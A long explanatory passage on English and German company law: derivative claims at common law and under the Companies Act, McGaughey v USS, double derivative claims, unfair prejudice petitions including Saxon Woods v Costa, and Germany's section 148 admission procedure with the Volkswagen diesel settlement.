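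Evidence is much harder to get for some claims than for others. If a director has sold the company's land to his wife, the land register may show it. If the directors ignored an internal warning about a dangerous product, the evidence is probably in papers that only the company has. ClientEarth could assemble a lot of material about Shell because Shell published its climate strategy, but it could not see the board's own reasoning.

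In July 2025 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda and some other places, took away one source of evidence that shareholders used to have later in a case (Briggs and Rose, 2025, *Jardine Strategic Limited v Oasis Investments II Master Fund Ltd*). The Jardine Matheson group held about 85% of the shares in Jardine Strategic, a Bermudian company, and in 2021 it took over the rest at $33 a share. Some former shareholders asked the Bermudian courts to set a fairer price, and wanted to see the legal advice the company had received when it chose that figure.

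Confidential legal advice is normally privileged, which means its owner can withhold it from an opponent in court. For about 140 years, English courts had made an exception called the Shareholder Rule. A company in a lawsuit with its own shareholders could not withhold legal advice from them, unless it had sought the advice when that lawsuit was under way or in prospect.

The original theory was that the advice partly belonged to the shareholders because their money had paid for it. Briggs and Rose rejected this because the money belonged to the company. Later judges had said that a company and its shareholders share an interest in the advice. Briggs and Rose thought this was often untrue, since shareholders disagree with one another and directors also have to consider employees and lenders. In this case the company wanted a low price and the departing shareholders wanted a high one.

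The Privy Council also refused to let judges decide the question case by case, because a director deciding whether to consult a lawyer needs to know whether the advice will stay confidential, and cannot predict what lawsuits may follow. It concluded that the rule had never had a proper justification, and directed courts in England and Wales to follow the decision too.

The law firm Foot Anstey, in *An end to the Shareholder Rule*, calls the ruling "another blow" to shareholders. The ruling should make little difference to whether a derivative claim gets permission, because the old rule only helped people who had reached the disclosure stage. After that, its effect depends on who warned the board. An engineers' report telling the directors that a product was unsafe is not privileged just because it is embarrassing. But if the company's lawyers told the directors that selling the product would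 breach their duties, the company can now usually keep that advice from the shareholder suing on its behalf.

Privilege does not cover advice sought to further a fraud or a crime, and a company can choose to waive privilege. Directors who defend themselves by saying they followed their lawyers' advice, as Westrip's board did, will normally have to show the court that advice.

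## McGaughey v USS and claims that reach into a subsidiary

On 21 July 2023, three days before the High Court refused ClientEarth permission for the second time, the Court of Appeal rejected another derivative claim about fossil fuels. Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies were academics with pensions in the Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS), one of the largest private pension schemes in the UK. A trustee company holds the scheme's investments for its beneficiaries, the people with pensions in it. McGaughey and Davies wanted to sue the trustee's directors. Neither man was a member of the company, so they could not use the Companies Act procedure and relied on the older case law instead.

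A shareholder in a parent company also has to rely on that case law if she wants to sue a subsidiary's directors on the subsidiary's behalf.

### Why the Act did not apply

The trustee is a company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. Its only members were its directors, so only the people McGaughey and Davies wanted to sue could have used section 260. *Fossil fuel divestment, directors’ duties, and derivative claims* (McGaughey, 2025) reports that employers and the lecturers' union could once remove the directors they appointed, but the board ended this in 2019.

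The Act replaced the common-law claim only for shareholders suing on behalf of their own UK company, as Kutner and Triggs (2024) explain in *Message in a Harbottle*. The common-law claim survives for subsidiaries, overseas companies, and organisations that are not companies, such as trade unions and limited liability partnerships (LLPs).

### The common-law test

Mr Justice Leech heard the case in the High Court and refused permission in May 2022. Ashdown (2022), in *Breach of trust, directors and corporate trustees*, sets out the four things he required of the claimants:

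- a sufficient interest in the claim, which lawyers call standing;
- a prima facie case that it fell within an exception to *Foss v Harbottle*;
- a prima facie case that the directors had done what the claimants alleged;
- circumstances that made a derivative claim appropriate.

McGaughey and Davies relied on the exception for fraud on the minority. They therefore needed a prima facie case that the directors had deliberately or dishonestly breached their duties, or had improperly benefited themselves, financially or otherwise, at the company's expense.

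Carelessness by directors is not enough on its own to support these claims. In *Abouraya v Sigmund*, Richards (2014) compares two older cases about directors who had allegedly sold a valuable asset for far too little. The court struck out the claim in *Pavlides v Jensen* (1956), where the buyers were outsiders, but the judge in *Daniels v Daniels* (1978), where the buyer was one of the directors, held that the shareholders could sue.

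A derivative claim at common law still requires that the wrongdoers control the company. An even split of votes between the claimant and the wrongdoer is enough, because the wrongdoer can then block any decision to sue. The directors were the trustee's only members, so control was not the main problem for McGaughey and Davies.

A prima facie case is also harder to show than at the first stage under the Act, because the judge considers the defendants' evidence too. The Court of Appeal softened this a little. Linklaters' *UK Court of Appeal confirms derivative action relating to climate change* reports that when a question cannot be answered from documents, such as whether a director acted in good faith, the judge should not assume that the directors' account would be believed at trial.

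### Why each claim failed

The first claim concerned the scheme's 2020 valuation, after which the trustee raised contributions and cut future pensions. McGaughey puts the cuts at roughly 30%. He and Davies said the directors had ignored later figures that made the scheme look healthier. Leech held that, even if this was true, the trustee company had lost nothing. It was better off, because it would owe less in pensions and receive more in contributions. Even if the people it served were much poorer, the company had no loss of its own to recover.

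The second claim was that the cuts indirectly discriminated against women, younger people and ethnic minorities. Here the company might have lost money, because it might have had to pay compensation to the victims, but they could sue the company themselves. Neither claimant was a victim, and Leech saw no connection between the compensation and the claimants' pensions. The directors had also taken legal advice that the changes were lawful.

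The third claim was about the scheme's running costs, which had allegedly risen by 320% between 2007 and 2020. The company accepted that wrongly depleting the scheme's assets would cause the company a loss, which could affect the beneficiaries if the scheme could not pay their pensions. This was the only claim that met Leech's loss requirement. It failed because the claimants did not allege that the directors had used their control to pay themselves more, and because the allegations lacked detail.

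The fourth claim was that the directors had no adequate plan to sell the scheme's fossil fuel investments. McGaughey and Davies argued that using investment powers in a way that risks significant financial harm is an improper purpose under section 171, and they also relied on section 172. They cited a study by Imperial College Business School and the International Energy Agency in which renewable power had earned better returns than fossil fuels. USS had also sold or given up most of its £450 million of Russian assets after the invasion of Ukraine. They said fossil fuel investments would eventually be almost worthless if governments kept to the Paris Agreement.

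Lady Justice Asplin, who gave the Court of Appeal's judgment, found no prima facie case that the company had suffered a loss. McGaughey complains that she did not discuss the evidence for one. A fuller explanation would have helped, but the evidence had gaps. The study compared two kinds of investment across the market, so it did not show what USS's own holdings had cost it. Losses after an invasion did not show that the directors had used their powers improperly. There was also evidence that the board had adopted principles for moving towards net zero and received annual training on climate change, and that the latest training had included advice against divestment as a way to reach net zero.

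The claimants also had to show that the directors were acting in their own interests. They pointed to a USS survey in which a large majority of respondents favoured divestment, and to the directors' careers, including one director's past work in the coal industry. Asplin replied that only a tiny proportion of the scheme's active members had completed the survey. McGaughey fairly points out that USS could have surveyed more members. But even a much larger survey would have shown only that the directors disagreed with the beneficiaries, not that they were disloyal to the company.

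### Why the company itself must have lost something

The Court of Appeal wanted the claimant's harm to correspond to the company's so that both would have the same interest in the lawsuit. Otherwise, a person could sue in the company's name over a private grievance.

A shareholder usually has the link automatically, because her shares fall in value when the company loses money, but a member of a pension scheme may not. Ashdown notes that the rules of a defined benefit scheme usually fix what each person receives, as long as the scheme has enough money. The fund could therefore lose £1 billion without reducing anyone's pension. Asplin also stressed that the trustee company was legally separate from the scheme, and that having a pension in the scheme was not like owning shares in the company. McGaughey objects that the beneficiaries' contributions ultimately paid for the company too, so their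 economic position was much the same as a shareholder's.

More broadly, he argues that the common law should not require a member to show a loss to the company or a benefit to the directors, because the Act requires neither. Directors can break some duties, including the duty to use their powers for proper purposes, without causing a loss or gaining anything. He cites *Industrial Development Consultants v Cooley* (1972), in which a director had to hand over his profit from a contract that the company was unlikely to have won. The case shows that a company can have a good claim without a loss. But the company itself brought the claim, so the case does not settle who else may sue on a company's behalf.

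McGaughey preferred an earlier statement by Mr Justice Briggs that a court may let someone with "a sufficient interest" sue for the benefit of all a company's stakeholders. Asplin chose the narrower rule in *Abouraya*. The result is odd, because Parliament relaxed the old restrictions for members but left them in place for people the Act does not cover, who may have no other way to hold the directors to account. Still, the Act gave the new claim only to members, so it is hard to infer that Parliament wanted judges to relax the rules for everyone else.

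The loss does not always have to be financial. In *Estmanco v Greater London Council* (1982), the council set up a non-profit company to manage a block of 60 flats and promised the company it would try to sell them all. Each buyer received a share, but the shares carried no votes until every flat was sold. After 12 sales, control of the council changed, and it decided to house disadvantaged families in the remaining flats. The company's directors sued to enforce the promise, and the council used its votes to stop them. The judge let a flat owner continue the case because the council had destroyed the scheme under which she and the other buyers had bought their flats and shares.

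*Estmanco* helps a claimant whose company exists for something other than profit, but the company and its shareholders must still have been harmed, so it does not help someone whose only complaint is that the company endangered the public. A dangerous project may even have made the company richer before it goes wrong.

Kutner and Triggs suggest that statutory claims also require a loss. That seems too strict, since the Act expressly covers a director's proposed acts, which may not have caused the company any loss yet. But a member suing over a future danger still has to explain how it threatens the company.

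### The alternative in trust law

Leech would also have refused the fossil fuel claim as a matter of discretion, because the claimants could sue the trustee directly for breach of trust. The declaration they wanted was vague, and he doubted it would serve any useful purpose. He would not have refused permission for the valuation and running costs claims just because the claimants could sue the trustee instead, since a trust claim would have required some way of representing about 470,000 people.

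The Court of Appeal agreed with him about the fossil fuel claim. Asplin said that derivative claims are not a way to avoid other procedural hurdles, and that the claimants might have used a "beneficiary derivative claim", in which a beneficiary sues a third party on behalf of the trust. McGaughey says the court first raised this possibility at 3.46 pm on the day before the hearing, and that earlier cases had suggested it would not work against a trustee company's directors. Asplin said only that the underlying argument was "not unarguable", which gives a claimant little to rely on.

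The appeal failed on every ground, and USS (2023) reported that the claimants had to contribute to its costs. By then USS had said it would reverse the pension cuts. McGaughey counts this as a victory for the lawsuit, though the decision also followed years of strikes and the September 2022 mini-budget.

### Double derivative claims

Most large businesses are groups in which a parent company owns many subsidiaries. If a subsidiary's director steals from it, the subsidiary has the right to sue, and the parent is the subsidiary's member. If a shareholder in the parent sues to enforce the subsidiary's right, her claim is called a double derivative claim, or a multiple derivative claim if there are more companies in between.

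Section 260 does not cover these claims, because the shareholder is not a member of the subsidiary. Briggs had to decide in *Re Fort Gilkicker* (2013) whether Parliament had therefore abolished them. An LLP owned all of Fort Gilkicker Ltd, and one of the LLP's members, a company called Universal, wanted to sue Fort Gilkicker's director, Mr Pearce. The board was not going to sue him, and CMS's *Common law multiple derivative actions* explains that the LLP could not bring a claim without his co-operation.

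Briggs concluded "on balance" that the older claim had survived, according to an extract from his judgment on the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2013). Before 2006, the courts used a single procedure to let a suitable person sue on a company's behalf, and he held that the Act had not abolished its use by a parent's shareholders. He also followed Lord Millett's reasoning in a Hong Kong case that a theft from a subsidiary indirectly hurts the parent's shareholders, so they have a real interest in recovering the money.

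Some commentators doubted the decision, but Richards endorsed it a year later in *Abouraya*. Waleed Abouraya and Anja Sigmund each held one of the two shares in a Hong Kong company, which owned an English metals trader and a Swiss company. Abouraya accused Sigmund of moving the English company's money and a valuable contract to the Swiss one. Richards accepted that the English company had a prima facie case against her.

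Richards refused permission because Abouraya had not lost anything as a shareholder. The Swiss company gained whatever the English company lost, and the Hong Kong parent owned both. There was also no prima facie case that Sigmund had benefited personally. Abouraya's real concern was that the English company might be unable to repay money he said it owed him, and Richards did not think a derivative claim was a proper way to help a creditor.

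A claimant has a better chance when the wrongdoer has gained and the owners are deadlocked. The law firm Rosling King describes a double derivative claim that a judge allowed to continue because the alleged wrongdoer shared control of the companies with the claimant. The defendant did not object.

### A foreign parent with a UK subsidiary

Suppose an investor owns 1% of Parent, a company incorporated abroad that owns every share in Sub, an English company. Google DeepMind is in a similar position to Sub, as its ultimate parent is the American company Alphabet.

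Parent is Sub's only member. Parent could bring a statutory claim against Sub's directors, although replacing them and having Sub sue would be simpler. If Sub became insolvent, its liquidator could sue. The investor is not a member of Sub, so she would need a double derivative claim.

If a director of Sub takes £100 million for himself, the investor's holding falls by about £1 million. She can show a loss to Sub, Parent and herself, and a benefit to the wrongdoer. If the director moves the money to another company that Parent wholly owns, she has lost nothing and her claim fails, as Abouraya's did. If he loses the £100 million through carelessness, she has lost money but he hasn't benefited, so her claim also fails. It fails too if he honestly takes a risk with public safety that has not cost Sub anything.

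Even for theft, she has to show wrongdoer control. An honest board at Parent could dismiss the director and make Sub sue him, so she would probably need evidence that the wrongdoers could block a lawsuit at Parent as well. If Parent's own directors had approved the conduct, she might do better to sue them on Parent's behalf under the law of Parent's home country.

English courts can hear a double derivative claim even if the parent is foreign, but it is less clear which country's law decides whether the investor may bring it. The courts generally apply the law of the place of incorporation to questions about how a company is run, so English law is the natural choice for the duties of Sub's directors. But the investor is also acting for Parent, so arguably the law of the place where Parent is incorporated should decide whether she can represent it. If Parent were a Delaware company, she might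 then have to satisfy Delaware's demand rule as well as the English test. Richards applied the English test in *Abouraya* without discussing whether Hong Kong law should govern Abouraya's right to act for the parent, so a defendant could still raise the point.

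## Saxon Woods v Costa and the unfair prejudice petition

A minority shareholder who falls out with the people running a British company will usually bring an unfair prejudice petition instead of a derivative claim. She complains of harm to her own interests, and if she wins, the judge will probably order someone to buy her shares. Riley (2025) writes in *Unfair prejudice* that this now seems to be the most popular remedy for mistreated minorities. The Supreme Court first interpreted the main duty in section 172 in one such petition in July 2026, three years after Trower had applied it in ClientEarth's claim against Shell.

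### Who can petition, and over what

The rules are in sections 994 to 996 of the Companies Act, under the heading *Protection of members against unfair prejudice* (2006). Any member can petition, however few shares she owns, and so can someone who has inherited shares but is not yet on the register. An investor who holds shares through a nominee faces the same obstacle as in a derivative claim.

A petitioner does not need the court's permission, because she is asserting her own interests as a member rather than the company's rights. If the petition is hopeless, it is up to her opponents to apply to have it struck out.

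She has to show that those in charge have run the company's affairs in a way that is unfairly prejudicial to some or all of its members, including her. A single act by the company is enough, even a proposed one. The conduct must be both prejudicial and unfair. If a struggling company issues new shares at a fair price to avoid collapse, her percentage stake falls, but that may not be unfair.

A petitioner does not have to prove that a director broke a duty. Unfairness often means going back on an agreement between the members. In *O'Neill v Phillips* (1999), the owner of an asbestos-stripping business had given an employee a quarter of the shares and discussed raising this to half. The House of Lords held that the owner could change his mind because he had never promised the extra shares. A petition will also usually fail if the majority has offered to buy the petitioner out at a fair price.

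Bad management is seldom enough for an unfair prejudice petition to succeed. The judge in *Re Elgindata* (1991) thought that people who buy shares accept the risk that the managers will not be very good. Serious mismanagement can be enough, as it was in *Re Macro (Ipswich)* (1994), but if a petitioner only dislikes the board's strategy, the court will defer to the board much as it did in ClientEarth's case.

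### Why the usual order is a buy-out

Under section 996, a court that finds unfair prejudice can make any order it thinks fit. It can regulate the company's future conduct, order the company to do or stop doing something, or prevent it from changing its articles. The most common order, according to No5 Chambers' *Shareholders rights and remedies under the Companies Act 2006* (2023), is for other members to buy the petitioner's shares. Occasionally the company buys them instead.

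*The effectiveness of shareholder dispute resolution in private companies* (Iqbal, 2008) explains why a buy-out suits the typical dispute. People often set up private companies with friends or relatives, and when the relationship breaks down, the majority tries to squeeze the minority out. A buy-out separates them and lets the business continue. It also gives the petitioner a buyer, whom she might otherwise struggle to find, since few outsiders want a minority stake in a company whose owners are fighting. She could ask the court to wind up the company instead, but *A Practical Guide to Unfair Prejudice Petitions* (Newington-Bridges, 2016) points out that she may not want that if the business is viable and profitable.

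The judge can also authorise someone to sue in the company's name, on whatever terms he chooses. This would be much like a derivative claim, but without the permission test in sections 261 to 264. It is a slow way to sue a director, because the petitioner must win her petition and then fight a second lawsuit.

The petition can be slow and expensive. According to Iqbal, the Law Commission found that 14 petitions in one series of law reports went to a full trial between 1988 and 1997, and the hearings lasted 16 days on average. The hearing in *Elgindata* took 43 days and cost £320,000, for shares that the judge valued at £24,600. The loser normally pays the costs, and a petitioner cannot usually get a costs indemnity because she is not suing for the company's benefit. Iqbal's interviews with 15 barristers suggested that clearer law and more mediation had since led people to settle earlier.

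It is hard to say how much more common petitions are than derivative claims. *The Business and Property Courts of England and Wales, 2025* counts 9,136 company cases issued in London that year, but these include many other kinds of case. The figure of 14 trials leaves out every petition that settled. Lawyers agree that petitions are much more common, and they are very likely right, because there are fewer than three applications a year for permission to continue a derivative claim.

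### No fixed time limit

A petitioner can also complain about events from long ago. Zedra, a Jersey trust company that held 13.2% of the online retailer THG, petitioned in 2019. Three years later it tried to add a complaint that THG had excluded it from a bonus share issue more than six years earlier. The Court of Appeal held that petitions had a time limit of 12 years, or six if the petitioner wanted money, so Zedra was too late.

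The UK Supreme Court reversed this by four to one in February 2026. It explained in *THG Plc (Respondent) v Zedra Trust Company (Jersey) Ltd (Appellant)* (2026) that the 12-year limit applies to claims that enforce an obligation, whereas section 994 only provides remedies. The six-year limit for money claims did not apply either, because a judge can award money to a petitioner who has not asked for it, or refuse it to one who has. Lord Burrows dissented and would have applied the six-year limit.

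Littleton Chambers' *Supreme Court Limitation Act does not apply to unfair prejudice petitions* (2026) notes that a judge can still refuse relief because of unreasonable delay, or adjust the order to account for it.

### The sale that did not happen

Spring Media was the holding company of a group that provided creative services to fashion, beauty and luxury brands. Mark Loy founded the business with two others in 1996. When he wanted to expand to New York in 2012, he brought in outside investors, including Francesco Costa, who became chairman.

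In 2016 the company and its shareholders agreed to work together in good faith towards selling the business by the end of 2019. The board left the sale to Costa. He thought a later sale would fetch a much better price, so he set out to delay it without telling most of his colleagues. According to Briggs (2026), in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Francesco Costa (Appellant)*, the trial judge found that Costa kept every director but one out of the process and aggressively rebuffed those who asked about it. The judge also found that he gave the bankers and lawyers instructions that did not provide for a sale in 2019, and let the board believe that the company was keeping to the agreement.

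He got his delay. Then the pandemic ruined the business, and with it any prospect of a good sale.

Saxon Woods, which held 22.33% of the shares for a trust that Loy had set up, petitioned for Costa to buy those shares at their 2019 value. A derivative claim would not have suited the case well, because if the investors had sold their shares, the money would have gone to them, not the company.

The trial judge found unfair prejudice but no breach of section 172. He thought Costa sincerely believed he was acting in everyone's interests, and summed up Costa's attitude as "they will thank me in the long run". He therefore ordered a buy-out only if Saxon Woods could prove that an honest sale process would have produced a final offer of more than $75 million, net of debt, which is difficult to prove because the sale never took place.

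In June 2025 the Court of Appeal found that Costa had breached section 172 and removed the condition. It held that he had been dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, whatever he thought of his own conduct. He had to pay Saxon Woods its full proportion of the company's 2019 value, with no discount for holding a minority of the shares. If the High Court valued the company at $100 million, he would owe about $22 million. Solicitors Journal's *Saxon Woods v Costa* (2026) reports that the court has yet to fix the amount. The UK Supreme Court's *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Costa (Appellant)* (2026) notes that Costa was not a shareholder himself, though he had a large indirect interest.

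### Acting in good faith as well as thinking in it

Costa appealed. Section 172 requires a director to act in the way "he considers, in good faith," will best promote the company's success. Costa's barrister argued that "in good faith" describes only how the director thinks, so Costa could not have breached section 172 by secretly causing a delay if he honestly believed it was best for the company.

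The five Supreme Court judges rejected this on 14 July 2026. Briggs, who wrote the judgment, admitted that strict grammar might favour Costa. But the Act tells judges to interpret directors' duties in line with the older law those duties replaced, and under that law it was never enough for a director to say he believed he was being loyal. In an 1878 case, directors who had improperly paid out the company's capital said they had thought the payments were proper. The judge refused to "dive into the recesses" of their minds to find out whether they had.

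Briggs also noted that Spring Media's articles gave the job of running the company to the board, which decided by majority. A director who disagreed with his colleagues had to tell them so and try to persuade them. Costa's reading would have let any director who was sure of himself deceive the rest, which Briggs called "a recipe for chaos and paralysis". For this purpose Costa's colleagues were the company, so by hiding his plan from them he hid it from the company.

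Briggs made disloyalty the test, where the Court of Appeal had used dishonesty, because a director already owes the company loyalty. He treated dishonesty as one kind of evidence of disloyalty. He declined to decide whether Costa would have breached section 172 simply by making the company break its agreement. A board may have good reasons to reconsider a contract when circumstances change.

Lawyers describe the ruling differently. Erskine Chambers' *Saxon Woods Investments Limited and others (Respondents) v Francesco Costa (Appellant)* (2026), from the chambers of the barristers who won, calls the test "essentially objective". Cleary Gottlieb's *Thinking Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) calls the decision "largely confirmatory rather than revolutionary". The second description seems the safer guide. Judges will still accept a director's genuine view of what is good for the company, and they apply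 the objective standard to how he pursues it. Briggs also pointed out that Costa had plainly broken section 171, because he used the power his colleagues had given him to defeat the purpose for which they gave it.

### What this changes in ClientEarth v Shell

Trower's statement that section 172 concerns what a director actually believed is now incomplete, because a sincere director can breach the section by misleading or bypassing the board. But the result in *ClientEarth v Shell* would almost certainly be the same, because Shell's directors had adopted their strategy together and published it, and ClientEarth did not accuse any of them of deceiving the others. Briggs's judgment also does not support ClientEarth's argument that an irrational decision is itself a breach of section 172. He confirmed that judges should not replace the directors' view of the company's interests with their own.

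Comparing Shell's 2050 target with Spring Media's agreement to sell would have helped ClientEarth only if one director had defeated a decision that belonged to the whole board, as Costa did. In both cases the board had settled on a goal and somebody was allegedly failing to pursue it, but when the board itself moves slowly towards its own target, or drops it, nobody has taken the decision away from it. The comparison would work if, say, an executive director had told the others that the plan would reach net zero while knowing that it could not.

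Sales, one of the judges who agreed with Briggs, had already advised future claimants to attack how directors reach decisions. *Saxon Woods* makes that advice more useful when someone has corrupted the process. If the directors were honest but badly informed, the claimant still has to rely on the duty of care in section 174.

### A risk the board accepts and a risk it never hears about

Suppose engineers tell a chemical company that one of its storage tanks has a 1 in 50 chance of failing each year. The directors read the report, debate it, and honestly decide that replacing the tank can wait. They have not breached section 172, even if most people would think the decision was bad. To establish a breach, a claimant would have to prove that no reasonable board could have made that decision.

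Now suppose only the managing director sees the report. He is convinced that replacing the tank would bankrupt the company, so he tells the board that the tank passed inspection. He has breached section 172, even if keeping the tank was a sensible gamble that the board would have accepted. But if the tank fails and the company claims compensation from him, it will probably have to show that the board would have prevented the loss had it known the truth.

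The distinction therefore depends mainly on who had the chance to decide, and little on how dangerous the tank was. Judges can apply it easily because they do not need to assess the risk. It also means that a fully informed board can take a far greater risk with public safety than the managing director did and be less likely to be found in breach of section 172.

Some cases fall in between, as when the managing director says nothing because he thinks the report is wrong. Briggs said that a director must tell his colleagues what he thinks is the best course, relying on earlier cases that treat disclosure as part of loyalty. But Costa had lied to defeat a plan the board had already adopted. It is less clear that an honest omission breaches section 172 when the board has no policy on the subject, and a judge might treat it as carelessness instead.

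The whole board might also know about the tank and hide the danger from shareholders. Briggs's reasoning does not obviously cover this, because the people who represent the company already know about the danger. Shareholders would have to rely on other rules, such as those against misleading investors. The same gap would exist if an AI company's directors all knew about alarming safety test results and kept them from the public.

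A shareholder who suspects that one director has deceived the other directors may find a petition more useful than a derivative claim. She can reach disclosure of documents without passing the permission test, as long as she can plead enough to keep the petition from being struck out.

### Why it does little for a small shareholder in a listed company

Petitions work best in companies like Spring Media, where a few investors know each other and have agreed how to treat one another. Iqbal cites research for the government's company law review which found that over 70% of British companies had only one or two shareholders.

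A person who buys shares on the stock exchange usually has no such agreement. In *Re Astec (BSR)* (1998), the judge held that investors in a listed company are entitled to assume that its public documents contain all the rules, so a shareholder cannot rely on private understandings. A foolish risk taken by the board generally harms all shareholders alike, and a shareholder will find it hard to show that this was unfair rather than just bad management.

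The usual remedy, a buy-out, is also of little use to her, because she can already sell her shares on the market. If she wants to change what the company does, a buy-out won't help, because it removes her from the company. A judge could in theory order a listed company to change its behaviour, but would have the same worries about supervising the business as Trower had.

Other kinds of lawsuit do not make up for this. Armour and colleagues found that people rarely sued directors of British public companies under securities or insolvency law either. Section 995 lets the Secretary of State bring an unfair prejudice petition after certain official investigations, which would spare shareholders the expense. But the Secretary of State, too, must show unfair harm to the company's members, so a danger to the public alone would not be enough.

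## Germany's admission procedure and ownership thresholds

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints the managers, oversees them and represents the company in disputes with them. If a manager's breach of duty has cost the company money, the supervisory board normally decides whether to sue. A British company has one board, which decides whether to sue its own members.

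### The supervisory board's duty to sue

In 1997 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), limited a supervisory board's freedom to decide against suing a manager. In the case, *ARAG/Garmenbeck*, two members of the supervisory board of ARAG, an insurer, had challenged the board's decision not to sue the chairman of the management board. The ruling requires a supervisory board to investigate whether the company may have a claim against its managers. Verse (2025), in *Die Aktionärsklage nach § 148 AktG*, explains that the board must then pursue any claim that is likely to succeed, unless reasons concerning the company's own welfare weigh at least as heavily against doing so.

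English judges generally treat whether to sue as a business judgment for the directors, but a German supervisory board with a good claim against a manager has to sue or justify not suing. It can justify not suing by citing the damage a lawsuit would do to the company, but not sympathy for the manager.

This duty has not removed the conflict of interest, as Gelter (2011) explains in *Why do Shareholder Derivative Suits Remain Rare in Continental Europe?* The supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers, so suing them may expose its own failures and even make its members liable. If the wrongdoer sits on the supervisory board, the management board decides whether to sue, and it is reluctant to sue the people who appoint it.

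Verse reports that companies now pursue claims against their managers more consistently, which partly explains why shareholders seldom try to bring such claims on the company's behalf. Shareholders can also vote at a general meeting to make the company sue.

### What section 148 requires

Germany introduced its present derivative claim in 2005, in section 148 of the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), and has hardly changed it since. The legislature adopted most of a draft published by the law professor Peter Ulmer, who had studied American shareholder suits in the late 1990s. Shareholders must first ask a court to admit their claim. If it does, they can bring the claim in their own names against members of either board.

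The applicants need 1% of the company's share capital, or shares with a total nominal value of €100,000. Several shareholders can combine their holdings. Nominal value is the fixed amount of capital that a share represents, which can be far below its market price. In a large company, the second threshold is much easier to meet. If a company has a billion shares with a nominal value of €1 each, trading at €50, a 1% stake would cost €500 million, while the 100,000 shares needed for the second threshold would cost €5 million.

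The shareholders must also have held enough shares before the alleged breach or loss became known. An activist therefore cannot buy shares after reading about a scandal and then sue over it, although in Britain she could do so with a single share.

The applicants must also have asked the company to sue, without success. Gelter notes that Germany is the only continental country he studied that copied this demand requirement from the United States. Most Delaware claimants avoid making a demand by arguing that it would be futile, but applicants in Germany must always make one.

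To meet the hardest condition, the applicants must prove facts that justify a suspicion that dishonesty, or a gross breach of the law or the company's articles, has caused the company a loss. The prevailing view is that the suspicion must be more likely than not to be correct. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, because the legislature did not want a small minority to force the company into court over minor lapses. Most complaints that a board honestly misjudged a risk would probably fail this condition.

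Finally, the court must refuse the application if overriding reasons relating to the company's welfare count against the claim. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) traced this condition back to *ARAG/Garmenbeck* in a ruling about Volkswagen, *Urteil vom 30. September 2025* (2025). It mentioned reasons such as further damage to a company's reputation, a long case that keeps a scandal in the news, harm to the working atmosphere, and the demands on the boards' time. English judges consider similar factors, but a German applicant loses on this ground only if these factors outweigh the case for suing.

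The company can still sue the board members itself at any time. If it does, the shareholders' own claim ends and the company has to reimburse their costs.

### Costs

If the court refuses to admit the claim, the shareholders normally pay everyone's costs, unless the refusal was based on the company's welfare and the company did not tell them its reasons in time. Once the court has admitted the claim, the company must reimburse their costs even if they lose, unless they gained admission by misstating the facts deliberately or through gross negligence. A British claimant has to ask a judge for this protection and may get only part of it.

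German fees are also more predictable, because the loser pays the other side's lawyers at official rates based on the value of the dispute. For an admission application, the court normally caps that value at €500,000. Verse calculates that the bill for an application at the cap would be €30,341.30, including the applicant's own lawyer. This assumes that the application is against three managers who each have their own lawyer, and that the company takes part on their side.

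An applicant may spend more than this. Specialist lawyers often charge more than the official rates, and she cannot recover the difference even if she wins. She must also fund the main lawsuit herself, and the company reimburses her only after it ends.

### Seven applications and no successes

A study published in 2020 found only six applications for admission in the first 14 years of section 148, all of which failed. Verse found one more since then, which also failed. British courts granted permission more often, in eight of 22 applications over about eight years.

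Courts published their reasons for refusing admission in only two cases. In both, the shareholders had not produced enough facts to support a suspicion of serious wrongdoing.

Shareholders have only a limited right to ask questions at general meetings, so to get evidence they often need a special audit, in which an independent auditor investigates the boards' conduct. If the majority votes against one, a minority large enough to use section 148 can ask a court to appoint the auditor. But appeal courts will order an audit only if the applicants show that dishonesty or a gross breach is more likely than not. Verse calls this a vicious circle, because shareholders need much of the evidence before they can get the audit that would provide it.

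Some shareholders tried to avoid section 148 by suing in New York, where they would need no minimum stake and could hire lawyers for a contingency fee. They sued board members of Bayer over its takeover of Monsanto, of Deutsche Bank over compliance failures, and of Volkswagen over its diesel scandal. They argued that section 148 was a rule of German court procedure, so American courts did not have to apply it. New York courts rejected this argument in the Bayer and Deutsche Bank cases, holding that section 148 is part of the company law that governs a German corporation wherever the case is heard.

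German lawyers disagree about how to reform the procedure. In 2014 the business law section of the Juristentag, a conference that recommends changes to the law, voted 27 to 26, with 20 abstentions, to relax the requirement of dishonesty or gross breach. It also proposed letting shareholders ask a court to appoint a special representative, who would pursue the claim at the company's expense. The legislature has not adopted either proposal.

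### Volkswagen settles with its former executives

Volkswagen shows how much a German company can recover without a derivative claim. In September 2015 it disclosed a problem affecting about 11 million diesel vehicles. Their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. By the end of 2020 the scandal had cost the group about €32.2 billion.

The supervisory board hired a law firm to investigate. The company concluded that its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, and Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi, had been negligent. It found no breach of duty by anyone else on either of its boards.

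In June 2021 Winterkorn, who had earned about €15 million a year from 2012 to 2014, agreed to contribute €11.2 million. Stadler agreed to contribute €4.1 million, entirely by giving up his own claims against Volkswagen and Audi. Insurers covering the group's directors agreed to pay about €270 million. In return, Volkswagen promised not to pursue its other current and former board members over the scandal. ADVANT Beiten's *D&O and Dieselgate* (2026) puts the whole package at about €288 million and says it protected around 170 other people.

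That is less than 1% of the scandal's €32 billion cost, which no group of executives could have repaid. No one has recovered anything under section 148. A shareholder would have struggled to bring this claim herself, because she would have had to show something worse than ordinary negligence.

However, the supervisory board recommended a deal that protected its own members. Volkswagen replies that its investigators found no breach by those members, and that it therefore gave up nothing of value. Shareholders had to take this largely on trust. A court had ordered a special audit in 2017, but the first auditor withdrew because of his age. The court appointed a second auditor in 2020, who had not finished when the shareholders voted on the deal in July 2021. After rulings by the Federal Constitutional Court in 2022, the order for an audit no longer stood.

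Under German law, a company cannot settle or waive a claim against a board member until three years after the claim arose. The shareholders must approve the deal, and a minority with 10% of the share capital can block it by formally objecting. At Volkswagen, more than 99% of the votes cast were in favour. Three large shareholders held about 90% of the voting rights, but the appeal court found that the smaller shareholders who voted had approved by a similar margin.

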